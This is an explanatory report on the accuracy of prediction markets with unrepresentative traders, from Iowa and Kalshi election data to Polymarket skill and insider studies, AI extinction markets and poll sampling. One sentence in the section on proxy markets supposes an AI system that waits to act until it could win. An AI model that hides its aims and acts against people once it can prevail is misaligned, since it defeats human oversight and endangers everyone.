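The University of Iowa ran a market on the 1988 presidential election that only members of the university could enter. Its prices were accurate even though its traders were a narrow group. In 1992 Robert Forsythe and three colleagues explained this with the marginal-trader hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, the average participant makes familiar mistakes, such as overrating a favourite candidate, but a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price.

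Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of winning, based on the best available evidence, and enthusiastic supporters have pushed the price to 60 cents. A trader who knows the evidence can sell contracts at 60 cents and expect to make 10 cents on each. She keeps selling until the price falls to 50 cents, she runs out of money, or she reaches a limit set by the exchange. Even if the supporters outnumber her a hundred to one, the price will reflect her judgement if she has enough money.

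The Iowa markets later built a good record. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites a comparison with 964 polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004, in which the market was closer to the result 74% of the time. However, polls taken months before an election are a weak benchmark because they are not designed to predict the result. The Iowa markets were also tiny, with investment capped at $500 per trader, and nobody had tested the hypothesis directly in a large public market.

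### A price as a money-weighted average

In Crane and Strumpf's model, each trader buys more contracts the further their own probability is above the price, and sells more the further it is below. Traders with more money trade more for the same difference. Purchases have to match sales, which gives

price = sum of (money × belief) ÷ sum of money

Suppose 90 amateurs stake $100 each and believe a candidate has a 70% chance, while 10 professionals stake $10,000 each and believe the chance is 50%. The average belief across the 100 traders is 68%. The amateurs stake $9,000 in total and the professionals $100,000, so the price is (9,000 × 70% + 100,000 × 50%) ÷ 109,000, or about 52%. If the exchange limits each trader's stake to $850, the professionals can stake only $8,500 in total and the price rises to about 60%.

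The limit adds eight percentage points of error if the true chance is 50%, but it makes the price more accurate if the amateurs are right and the true chance is 70%. Weighting by money helps only when the people with the most money at stake also have the best judgement.

The formula is a simplification, as Crane and Strumpf acknowledge. The economist Charles Manski pointed out in 2006 that a price need not equal the average belief. In his model, traders bet all their money on whichever side they think is underpriced. Each "yes" contract bought at price p needs someone to buy "no" at 1 − p, so the price settles where the share of money on "yes" equals p. A price of 50 cents then means only that half the money belongs to people who think the chance is above 50%, and the average belief could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. In this model, the price in the example would be 50% without the limit and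 about 51% with it, so the limit still moves the price towards the amateurs' belief, but by much less than under the formula.

The model also describes how an unrepresentative group could distort a price. The covariance identity for simple averages still holds, with each trader counted by money. Crane and Strumpf then consider traders who picture the electorate as more like themselves than it is. For small errors,

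price error ≈ sensitivity × ρ × selection gap

The selection gap is weighted by money. The projection factor ρ is 0 if traders judge the electorate correctly and 1 if they assume that everyone is like them. Sensitivity is how much a candidate's chance of winning changes with each point of expected vote. If traders' home areas are 20 points more Democratic than the country and ρ is 0.1, traders overestimate the Democratic vote by two points. In a close race, where each point of the vote might change the chance of winning by five points, the Republican's price would be 10 points too low.

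If ρ is zero, the price is correct no matter how large the selection gap is. The critics in 2024 saw a large selection gap and assumed the price must be wrong, without checking whether traders' bets followed their own type.

### Whose bets followed their politics

Kalshi's records do not include each trader's party, so Crane and Strumpf estimated it from how the trader's zip code voted. A trader in a zip code that voted 80% for Trump counted as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. Crane and Strumpf then compared the share of its money that each group placed on Republican positions, across all the election markets that favoured either party.

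| Trades per person | Share of traders | Share of money traded | Republicans' money on Republican positions | Democrats' money on Republican positions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 31.6% | 24.7% | 6.8 |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 57.4% | 50.5% | 6.9 |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 56.2% | 51.6% | 4.5 |
| More than 100 | 5.3% | 93.3% | 64.0% | 64.1% | −0.2 |

Political leaning affected how casual traders bet, but Crane and Strumpf detected no effect among the people who supplied 93% of the money. Among people with two to ten trades, those in strongly Republican zip codes put 37 percentage points more of their money on Republicans than those in strongly Democratic ones. Among people with more than 100 trades, the difference was −2.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. These figures understate the gap between individual Republicans and Democrats because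 few zip codes vote entirely for one party. The results for sex also differed from what the critics expected. Among people with ten or fewer trades, men put a smaller share of their money on Republicans than women did, and among more active traders there was no clear difference.

People who traded only once did badly. On the presidential race, they placed 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. The prices they paid implied that their contracts would pay off 44% of the time, but only 27.5% did. Even those from Republican areas mostly bet on Democrats, so many of them may have been attracted by cheap contracts with large payouts. People with more than 5,000 trades paid prices that implied they would win 51.8% of the time, and they won 50.8%. They came close to breaking even before fees, which suggests that they paid fair prices but had no great skill at picking the winner.

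The zero warrants caution because it appears only when traders are weighted by money, and that estimate depends on a small number of very large traders. If each person counts equally, a gap of 5.6 points remains among those with more than 100 trades. In a separate calculation that adjusted for age and sex, living in a zip code ten points more Republican was associated with about five more points of Republican betting among casual traders and 0.8 points among heavy traders. The 95% confidence interval for heavy traders ran from −0.3 to 2.4 points, so a modest effect is still possible.

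Second, many heavy traders hold contracts on both candidates and trade on changes in the price, buying at one price and selling at a slightly higher one. They have no overall bet on the winner for their politics to influence. These traders supplied about four fifths of the heavy traders' money, and their bets showed no partisan gap. Heavy traders who mostly backed one side did have a gap, of 4.8 points overall and about 20 points between strongly Republican and strongly Democratic zip codes, so frequent trading does not seem to stop people's politics from influencing their bets.

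### PredictIt and old New York

If large traders keep other traders' politics from affecting the price, a market that excludes them should do worse. PredictIt's $850 limit excludes large traders, and its data include party registration for some traders in the 2016 presidential race. Registered Republicans placed 58% of their shares on Trump, and registered Democrats placed 36%. The day before the election, which Trump won, PredictIt priced him at 22 cents.

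Crane and Strumpf attribute the 22-point gap between the parties to the limit. This is plausible, but PredictIt's users were also unusually interested in politics, and the data cover the whole campaign, not just the final month. Only 239 of the 962 traders were registered with a major party. A price of 22 cents doesn't prove bias either, since events with a 22% chance happen more than one time in five.

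The gap on PredictIt was smaller than the gap between strongly Republican and strongly Democratic zip codes among Kalshi's casual traders, which suggests that PredictIt's traders were no more partisan than Kalshi's small ones. Unlike on Kalshi, nobody on PredictIt could trade enough to outweigh the partisan traders. PredictIt's middling score in 2024 also fits this explanation, though one election cannot confirm it.

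New York's betting markets were unrepresentative in almost the opposite way from Kalshi. In 1900, brokers took election bets in the street outside the stock exchange, and newspapers printed the names and stakes of large bettors. Crane and Strumpf matched 80 of these bettors to the census. All were men, and 44% were bankers or brokers, compared with 0.6% of the city's men. Their median age was 41, versus 32 for men aged 15 and over. People without money to bet could promise to perform a stunt if they lost, such as pushing a peanut up a hill, but these bets did not affect the odds.

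From 1884 to 1940, the New York markets favoured the eventual winner in every presidential election but one, so accurate prices do not require young traders, anonymity or fast electronic trading. The reason for their accuracy is less clear, because there are no records of how each bettor's politics affected his bets. Newspapers were also more likely to name people who bet large sums, so the smaller bettors may have been more like the rest of the city.

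### The skilled minority on Polymarket

In a much larger study, Roberto Gomez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung examined 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. Their main conclusion, as Gomez-Cram puts it in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, is that accuracy comes from "a small, highly informed minority". About 3% of accounts make persistent profits, and their trades predict both later prices and final outcomes.

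To separate skill from luck, the four economists simulated each account's trading history 10,000 times. They kept the events, prices, amounts and timing the same but chose at random whether the account had bought or sold. They changed all the trades on one event together, because bets on the same event tend to win or lose together. An account counted as a skilled winner if its real profit was higher than in at least 95% of the simulations. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, reports that 3.14% of accounts passed. Another 29% made money without passing, and the economists classed them as lucky.

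A test with a 5% threshold could pass up to about 5% of people who traded at random, so the 3.14% is not itself evidence of skill. Repeating the test gives better evidence. The economists randomly divided the events into two sets, and 44% of the accounts that looked skilled in one set also looked skilled in the other. In published studies of mutual-fund managers, only about 10% keep a skilled rating. However, a random division puts events from the same period in both sets, so someone who backed Republicans in dozens of separate contests in 2024 might look skilled in both after one good night for the party.

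Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, are more doubtful that profits reflect skill. In $67 billion of Polymarket trades, they found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Traders' results persisted only modestly from month to month, which might reflect who stayed in the sample. Successful traders tended to offer a price and wait for someone to accept it, while unsuccessful ones tended to accept the available price. Both studies found that a few accounts take a large share of the gains, but it is less clear how much of their success comes from knowing more about the world rather than trading more patiently.

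Skill on Polymarket also does not necessarily mean skill at politics. Sports account for 42% of its markets and cryptocurrency for 37%, and someone who reads basketball injury reports quickly can pass the test as easily as someone who understands elections. Nechepurenko argues that the economists should have reported the results separately by subject.

On Kalshi, the heavy traders supplied nearly all the money, which is enough to explain their influence in the money-weighted model. On Polymarket, by contrast, the unskilled majority generated most of the trading but did not make prices more accurate, according to Gomez-Cram. A skilled minority can still guide the price if the majority's mistakes largely cancel out, or if the skilled traders act first when news arrives. The majority would be harder to outweigh if they all erred in the same direction.

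### Suspected insiders

Some traders may have known the outcome in advance. The test of skill cannot identify someone who opens an account, makes one bet on secret information and leaves, because a single success could be luck. The four economists therefore separately flagged any account whose owner opened it within seven days before an event, traded only on that event, traded at least $1,000, made at least $1,000 in profit and placed no trades after the event resolved. They found 1,950 suspected insiders, whose median profit was about $2,760.

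One of their case studies concerns the US operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. In April, US prosecutors charged a soldier involved in planning the operation with using classified information to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. According to Nechepurenko, one account the economists flagged made the same profit, to the dollar, as the indictment lists.

Most of the 1,950 flagged accounts may still be innocent. Nechepurenko points out that a newcomer who joins for one exciting event, wins and then loses interest would look the same, as would an experienced trader who opens a new account for each event. The economists also found that the flagged accounts' trades predicted outcomes very well, but this is largely because only profitable accounts could be flagged.

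Insiders are the extreme case of unrepresentative traders who improve a forecast, since one person who knows about a planned raid is more useful for predicting it than any cross-section of the public. But insider trades did not significantly reduce Polymarket's pricing errors overall. Akey and colleagues also think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' profits.

### Does a market need a crowd?

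*Political Leanings in Web3 Betting* (2024) reports that Polymarket's political markets were more accurate when more separate accounts took part, so traders outside the small minority that may set the price could still matter. Accuracy was poor and erratic in early 2021, when the exchange was new, and improved as it matured. Higher trading volume, however, may have added noise.

Part of the explanation may be that informed traders profit from other people's mistakes, so they have little reason to do research in a market with few casual bettors. Crane and Strumpf cite a 1982 theorem showing that perfectly rational traders who start with the same beliefs never trade. Popular markets also tend to be about elections with plenty of polls and news coverage, which are easier to forecast however many people trade. Either way, having enough traders seems to matter, and there is no sign that they need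 to resemble the electorate.

### One month of one election

The Kalshi study covers only the last month of one campaign, when forecasts of every kind are most accurate. Kalshi supplied the data and has a commercial interest in showing that its prices are accurate. Crane and Strumpf had to infer traders' sex, and they estimated traders' politics from zip codes.

A more serious problem is that prices on different exchanges are not independent. If a contract on Trump costs 57 cents on Kalshi and 60 cents on Polymarket, a trader can buy on the first and sell on the second, which pushes the prices together. Kalshi's price stayed within a few points of Polymarket's throughout the month, so Polymarket's traders may have set it. Crane has estimated that Americans account for only about 30% of Polymarket's trading. During the 2024 campaign, one Polymarket trader built up a position on Trump reported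 at more than $30 million. The Kalshi study can show that the politics of Kalshi's own traders did not distort its price, but it cannot show what determined that price. For the same reason, the good scores of the four largest markets are not independent of one another.

Prediction markets did less well in a second test, the 2026 midterm elections. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis which found that the markets did no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the campaign, but did better as election day approached and the polls became out of date. This suggests that studying only the final month of 2024 may have overstated Kalshi's accuracy. A few days before the midterms, Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report of surprises for the markets earlier in the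 year in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, compared its forecasters with Polymarket on 16 Senate races, using forecasts from the day before the midterms. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) gives average Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket. These scores assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, where counting was unfinished. If the Republican won, the superforecasters' lead would be slightly larger. In Iowa, where the Democrat won, the superforecasters had given him a 52% chance and Polymarket 43%. If he had lost, about three quarters of the superforecasters' lead would have disappeared.

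Lack of money does not explain Polymarket's lower accuracy. Radde (2026) reports in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* that people traded $1.9 billion on congressional races in the 2026 cycle, about five times the 2024 total. Polymarket also gave Democrats lower chances than the superforecasters did in Ohio and Michigan, both of which Democrats won. The 2024 and 2026 results are weak evidence of a steady Republican lean. A market with that lean would do well in 2024 and badly in 2026, which is roughly what happened, but the Senate results partly reflect the same national swing. Crane and Strumpf also cite economist Eric Zitzewitz's study of market returns from 1880 to 2025, which found no sign that candidates of the left or the right were overpriced.

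### When an unrepresentative market should still work

The election evidence suggests that unrepresentative traders can produce a good price when stakes are large, markets resolve promptly, information is public, and informed traders are free to bet against the majority. Markets on other subjects, including AI, need to meet these conditions before their prices deserve the same trust.

The potential profit has to be large enough to justify the work of finding a mispriced contract. A trader who discovers that a contract is five cents too cheap can make $50,000 if a million contracts are for sale at that price, but only $50 if there are a thousand. Kalshi's House markets were probably too small to make it worthwhile for anyone to study 24 districts carefully.

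Prompt resolution matters because it moves money from traders who bet badly to those who bet well. It also limits the interest traders give up while their money is tied up. If safe investments pay 4% a year, a contract certain to pay $1 in ten years is worth only about 68 cents today, so it could trade at that price even if every trader were sure of the outcome. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* examines one proposed remedy, in which exchanges pay interest on money held in contracts.

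Election traders could also draw on plenty of public information, including polls, past results and early-voting figures. Anyone willing to study it could learn enough to recognise a bad price. When only a few insiders know the relevant facts, the price reflects them only if those insiders trade, which may be illegal. Large stakes will attract confident traders even when nobody knows the facts, but they cannot make those traders' forecasts accurate.

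Finally, the people who see a mistake need to be able to bet enough to correct it. PredictIt's limit prevented this, and a shortage of money can too. If the amateurs in the earlier example bet $10,000 each, like the professionals, the price would be 68%, the same as a simple average of everyone's beliefs. The make-up of the group would then matter as much as it does in a survey.

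## Markets and forecasting sites on AI

Four sites carry many of the public bets and forecasts about AI. Kalshi and Polymarket take bets in real money. Manifold uses a play currency called mana and lets any user open a market. Metaculus scores its forecasters on accuracy and takes no bets. Some of the sites' AI questions come close to meeting the conditions that let election markets work with unrepresentative traders, but the questions about catastrophe do not.

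### What people bet on

Much of the money goes to a monthly question about which company has the best AI model. The winner is the company whose model ranks first on the text leaderboard of Arena, a site where users compare the answers of different models. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026), trading on Polymarket's version reached $36.3 million for December 2025 but only $4.2 million for October 2026. Kalshi's version names individual models instead of companies. In October, none of its three listed models came first, so every contract lost.

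Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* argues that these markets are too poor in quality to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation, partly because the Arena leaderboard counts votes instead of scoring performance on tasks. Its author runs a company that sells AI forecasts, which compete with these markets, but the objection to the leaderboard is sound.

Other AI contracts are much smaller. Accrue's *Which company's AI will first hit 1550 on Chatbot Arena in 2026* shows $66,000 of trading across 32 possible outcomes. Asterisk counted 1,710 markets on policy outcomes, with $1.42 billion traded, but the biggest were about a government shutdown, a nominee to chair the US central bank and a ban on TikTok rather than AI.

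Questions about catastrophe appear mostly on Manifold and Metaculus. The figures below come from DeFi Rate, Struct's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of November*, Accrue's *Manifold Markets*, and two Metaculus questions: jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017) and will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024).

| Question | Site and date | Probability | People | Amount traded |
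|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Google have the best AI model at the end of November 2026? | Polymarket, November 2026 | 97% | Not given | $1.95 million on all companies and models, including Kalshi |
| Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of November 2025? | Polymarket, November 2025 | Not given | 1,302 | $514,000 |
| Will AI wipe out humanity before 2030? | Manifold, June 2026 | 5% | 1,105 | 7.3 million mana |
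| Will AI wipe out humanity before 2100? | Manifold, June 2026 | 14% | 814 | 4.2 million mana |
| Will humans go extinct before 2100? | Metaculus, October 2025 | 1% | About 1,800 | No bets |
| Will humans be extinct five years after artificial general intelligence? | Metaculus, October 2025 | 2% | 142 | No bets |

Manifold's traders put extinction by AI before 2030 at 5%, while Metaculus's forecasters put extinction from any cause before 2100 at 1%. The narrower event has the higher probability, so at least one figure must be wrong unless the risk rose sharply in the eight months between the two estimates.

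Forecasts can disagree even within one site. A reply to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* warns that Metaculus forecasts on related questions may be inconsistent because different users answer each one. Forecasts also depend on how the site combines the answers. *Is it so much to ask* quotes an older series of questions that implied a 12.2% chance that the population would fall by more than 95% by 2100. When Metaculus gave more weight to forecasters with good records and corrected for calibration, the figure was 3.7%. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* had 44 forecasters, whose median was 1% and mean 19%. The median and mean would differ this much if 36 forecasters answered 1% and the other eight answered 99%.

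### Who takes part

There are no published figures on the age, sex or occupation of the people who trade or forecast on AI questions at any of the four sites. The available data cover all users of a site, most of whom may never trade or forecast on an AI question.

About three million of Kalshi's four million active users are male, and six in ten are aged 18 to 34, according to CBS News' *Prediction markets offer the lure of fast money* (2026). YPulse's *Prediction markets are betting on young women as an audience* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that women's share of Kalshi's users rose from 13% to 26% in ten months.

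The available data on Polymarket users cover only their behaviour. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) followed 11,989 accounts for six weeks. The median account made 46 trades, and the average trade was $6.50. One person may run several accounts, and the data do not include account owners' jobs, so they cannot be used to estimate how much of the money on the leaderboard contracts came from staff of AI companies.

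### Which AI questions resemble elections

The leaderboard contracts meet the conditions fairly well. They settle every month, anyone can see the current ranking, and a few million dollars is enough to reward someone who studies the ranking. Even if all the traders were young men, the price would not be much less accurate.

Prediction markets have a mixed but not damning record on AI. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reports that in December 2025, Polymarket gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March 2026 and 65% at the end of June. Anthropic won both months. One good run by Anthropic explains both misses, so they count as little more than one. Prices respond quickly to news. DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* reports that Anthropic's price rose from 54% at the start of April to 93.5% by mid-month, after the company released Claude Opus 4.7.

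The capability contracts settle on the same public leaderboard but have too little money in them to give traders much reason to correct errors. A trader who spots an error in one of 32 outcomes that share $66,000 might earn only a few hundred dollars. Asterisk found that among markets lasting 90 days or more, the more heavily traded ones were more accurate, but it found no clear relationship among shorter ones. This is a reason to be more skeptical of thinly traded contracts on distant milestones.

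Incidents pose a different difficulty because nobody announces them in advance. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, studied 208 unscheduled geopolitical events on Polymarket, such as military strikes. One day before the first report of each event, prices correctly predicted (at 50% or more) only 56% of them, compared with 100% of 51 scheduled central-bank decisions. Only about an eighth of the information in prices on geopolitical events concerned when something would happen. A price below 50% is not necessarily wrong, because an event with a 20% chance can still occur. But a serious AI accident would also be unscheduled, so a low price the day before would offer little reassurance.

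### A bias that trading did not remove

Market prices can be too high when few traders know better than the crowd. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 6,150 markets on Manifold in which 1,660 people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday, and other users traded on the answer. Final prices averaged 49.4%, but only 45.0% of the questions resolved yes, so prices were 4.4 percentage points too high. In markets on outside events, the excess was 0.9 points. Among markets whose final price was between 20% and 80%, where the outcome was still in doubt, the excess was 9.4 points for personal questions and 1.2 for outside events.

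Markets on people's own goals were overpriced because of how other traders moved prices on the first day. These traders pushed prices on outside events down by 4.5 points, towards the rate at which such events usually happen, but pushed prices on people's goals down by only 0.8 points, although fewer than half of those came true as well. Nearly all the markets opened at the default of 50%, and the overpricing appeared even where the person who set the goal never traded, so people betting on themselves did not cause it. Markets on outcomes the person would not want, such as falling ill, were not overpriced.

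The correction came late and largely from the one trader who knew how the work was going. That trader's orders accounted for 38% of the price movement towards the eventual outcome, compared with 9% for the creators of outside markets. Half of the personal markets had nine or fewer other traders. In those with at least 15, the excess over outside markets was 2.3 points, compared with 3.5 overall, so having more traders may reduce the excess, though the difference could be due to chance.

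Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether the other traders shared the person's hopes or took a stated plan as evidence. Either way, the traders erred in the same direction and too few informed people traded against them, so the market mostly lacked the marginal traders who may keep election prices accurate.

AI catastrophe markets on the same site are harder to correct. If their traders share an outlook on AI, whether gloomy or complacent, nobody has inside knowledge to counter it, as the thesis writer does about the unfinished draft. A statistical correction wouldn't help much either. When Chen and colleagues adjusted later prices for the bias in earlier markets, the Brier score improved by only 1.5%, and there are no earlier markets on extinction to learn from.

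### Why nobody can price extinction

Suppose a contract pays a dollar if AI kills everyone before 2030. A trader who believes there is a 30% chance of this would ordinarily value the contract at 30 cents, but she can't collect or spend the dollar if everyone is dead. The contract is therefore worth nothing to her, and she should sell it at any price above zero. So should a trader who puts the risk at one in a million. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* concludes that traders have an incentive to bet on "no" whatever they think. If traders care only about profit, the price falls to nearly zero and contains no information about what they believe.

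She could try buying at 5 cents and selling at 15 when the next alarming model comes out. But the later buyer cannot collect either, so the plan works only if someone is willing to lose the money.

Such people seem to exist on Manifold, where prices are 5% and 14% rather than zero. Manifold uses play money, so traders can buy "yes" to state a view without risking real money. A comment on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* calls such markets "mana-weighted polls", and *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* also compares them to opinion polls.

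Traders who think the price is too high have little reason to push it down. Someone who bought "no" on the 2030 question for 95 mana in June 2026 would gain 5 mana after three and a half years, a return of about 1.5% a year. On the 2100 question the return is about 0.2% a year. The prices therefore reflect the opinions of whoever chose to take part, weighted by how much mana they spent. Like a poll, they need a representative sample, and the make-up of this group of traders is unknown.

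Metaculus avoids the betting problem, but scoring has a similar one. A forecaster who receives a score only if humanity survives does best by putting the probability of extinction as close to zero as the site allows. According to a comment on Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus encourages forecasters to give their true beliefs on such questions, which relies on their honesty. Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used, at least gives forecasters a reason to make an effort.

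### The cost of waiting

Delay would distort prices even if everyone were certain to survive. The most a trader should pay for a contract is

probability × payout ÷ (1 + interest rate)^years

At 5% interest, a "yes" contract with a 10% chance of paying $1 in ten years is worth 0.10 ÷ 1.05^10, or about 6 cents, today. The matching "no" contract has a 90% chance of paying and is worth about 55 cents. Together they are worth 61 cents but cost a dollar, so traders cannot profitably correct a wide range of wrong prices. A trader who knows the true probability is 10% gains from buying "yes" only below 6 cents, and from buying "no" only when "yes" costs more than 45 cents. A price of 40%, four times the true probability, could therefore last for years because well-informed traders would gain nothing by trading against it.

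Paying interest on money held in contracts would narrow this range, but it would not help with contracts on extinction, because traders who bet on extinction and were right would not be alive to collect their winnings or the interest.

### Proxies that can pay out

Some traders have tried betting on events that people would survive and that might indicate how likely a catastrophe is.

One option is to count deaths. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* asks when AI will first cause at least a million deaths that its operators could not have foreseen. Its prices implied a 78% chance that this would happen by 2100, but only eight people had traded. Very large death tolls bring back the payout problem. A commenter on Manifold pointed out, about a billion-death question, that few people expect the site to exist in such a world.

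Markets on smaller death tolls avoid that difficulty but require extrapolation. Scrooge McDuck suggests that AI disasters may follow a power law, as pandemics and wars roughly do, so that each tenfold increase in deaths reduces the probability by a constant factor. Suppose traders give a 30% chance of an AI disaster with at least 1,000 deaths. If each tenfold increase halves the probability, the chance of eight billion deaths is about 0.25%. If each increase cuts it to a third, the chance is about 0.015%. The result depends mostly on the assumed factor, which no market has priced. Also, if an AI system waited to act until it could win, there would be no earlier, smaller disasters to extrapolate from.

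Questions about AI laws resolve clearly and within a few years, but the outcomes depend on politics as much as on danger. A strict AI treaty might follow a frightening accident or make one less likely, so a trader could reasonably raise or lower their estimate of extinction risk in response to it.

Questions about capability thresholds are the easiest to settle, and their answers show how fast AI is improving. They don't cover what happens after a threshold is reached, which is what the experts and superforecasters disagreed about most in 2022.

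Another market, hosted by Manifold (2024), uses researchers' opinions as a proxy for AI risk. It pays according to the median probability of an extremely bad outcome in AI Impacts' next survey of researchers. Traders can be paid before 2100, but they are forecasting what researchers will say. Even a price that predicted the survey result perfectly would reproduce the survey's errors, including any bias from who replied.

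### Industry staff as traders

Employees of AI companies know things that would make a market more accurate, such as when a model will be released. In 2023, according to *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted*, insiders traded play money on whether a public statement about extinction risk from AI would appear. The Center for AI Safety, which was preparing the statement, wanted the market removed.

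The sums have grown since then. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to an internal message quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not disclose the trades. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) describes 13 new accounts that bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI announced its browser. Unusual Whales, a firm that monitors trading, flagged 77 suspected insider trades around OpenAI events, according to Ben's Bites' *OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets like Polymarket*. These suspicious patterns don't prove that any of the traders worked at OpenAI.

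The largest case involves an employee of an AI company, but his bets were not about AI. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer. They allege that he used confidential company data to risk about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The bets concerned which celebrities would top Google's annual search rankings (Sidley, *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited*, 2026).

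Inside information can make a price more accurate, and a comment on the Manifold post argues that this is all it does in a market meant to provide information. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that the exchanges had courted insiders for this reason. But insiders can also drive other traders out of the market. Suppose an outsider thinks a model has a 50% chance of coming out this month and offers to sell "yes" contracts at 55 cents. She expects to make 5 cents on each contract she sells to another outsider. If one buyer in five is an employee who knows the release is coming, she loses 45 cents on that sale, and her average result across all sales is a loss of 5 cents per contract. She has to charge 60 cents to break even, or stop trading. Once enough outsiders stop, the employee has nobody to trade with, and the price no longer reflects the inside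 information.

The rules have tightened. OpenAI's policy forbids employees to use confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". Kalshi investigated a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast who had traded about $4,000 with what the exchange called "near-perfect" success (Fortune, 2026). Kalshi suspended and fined the editor, who was then fired. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these exchanges, filed its own civil complaint for insider trading on the day of the Google charges. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind against an employee of a public company and advises firms to check that their trading policies cover event contracts.

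These rules make traders on AI questions less representative of the people who know most about forthcoming models. This probably makes forecasts somewhat less accurate on release dates, but hardly affects their accuracy on catastrophe. Knowing a launch schedule gives an engineer an advantage of days or weeks, but nobody at an AI company has confidential information that settles whether a catastrophe will happen this century. On the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, industry staff's forecasts did not differ noticeably from those of other experts.

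### When software sets the price

Some of the traders are now AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays one founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. By July 2026, several AI systems had probably also reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, which scores both on the same kinds of question. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The comparison rests on an extrapolation, because the institute last collected the superforecasters' answers in 2024.

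Some programs trade less well. In the average market that Chen and colleagues studied, programs made about a fifth of the other traders' purchases. These purchases won about 17 percentage points less often than purchases by human strangers in the same market. Part of the gap may come from programs buying cheap long shots, which rarely win but pay well when they do.

A program has no age or sex to compare with a census, so the relevant measure is the number of separate judgements behind the price. If single forecasts typically miss by 10 points, the average of ten independent ones would miss by about 3. The average from ten programs built on similar language models, with a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, would miss by about 9. An exchange with thousands of active accounts run by such programs could therefore provide barely more information than a single forecaster.

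Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten put the same questions to forecasting systems from two companies. They gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8% that colds would become half as common by 2040, and 1% and 2.2% for a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. The agreement is reassuring if the systems reasoned separately, but much less so if they used similar models and the same web pages. Alexander did not change his mind about the treaty. He suspects that a record of forecasting elections and wars is weak evidence of accuracy on events this unusual, which is also the main doubt about human superforecasters on AI.

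The influence of AI trading systems on a market price depends on how much money their owners stake. If the systems win steadily, their owners can stake more on the next question, and the price moves towards the views the systems share. A shared mistake soon costs them money on a monthly leaderboard, but on a question about 2100 it costs them nothing for decades. AI companies would also have built many of the models that set the price on a question about their own products.

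## Opinion polls on AI risk

Trading and forecasting sites publish little about who answers their AI questions, while national pollsters publish much more because they want their results to represent a whole population. A well-made poll can describe what Americans or Britons think about AI risk better than a panel or a market can. Whether the answers also help estimate the risk depends on what the respondents know and how the pollsters ask.

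### How pollsters build a sample

Some pollsters use a probability panel. They draw home addresses at random and invite residents to join, so almost every adult has a chance of being invited. Pew Research Center recruits its American Trends Panel this way. It surveyed the panel entirely online until mid-2024 and gave tablets and data plans to members without internet at home (Pew Research Center, 2026). Members can now also answer by phone.

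Other pollsters use an opt-in panel, which people choose to join, usually for small rewards. Nobody knows how likely a given adult was to join, so the pollster depends on reweighting. YouGov, a British polling company, works this way. For a survey of 2,064 American adults in May 2026, CBS News and YouGov weighted the answers by gender, age, race, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

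Probability panels need weights too, because many of the people invited never join. Weighting makes a result less precise, since a few heavily weighted people can move it. Pollsters measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sampling methods increase the variance. For a share near 50%, the margin of error in percentage points is

98 × √(design effect ÷ number of respondents)

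The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.68 for a probability panel of 1,330 American adults. The margin of error is therefore 3.5 points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 790 people.

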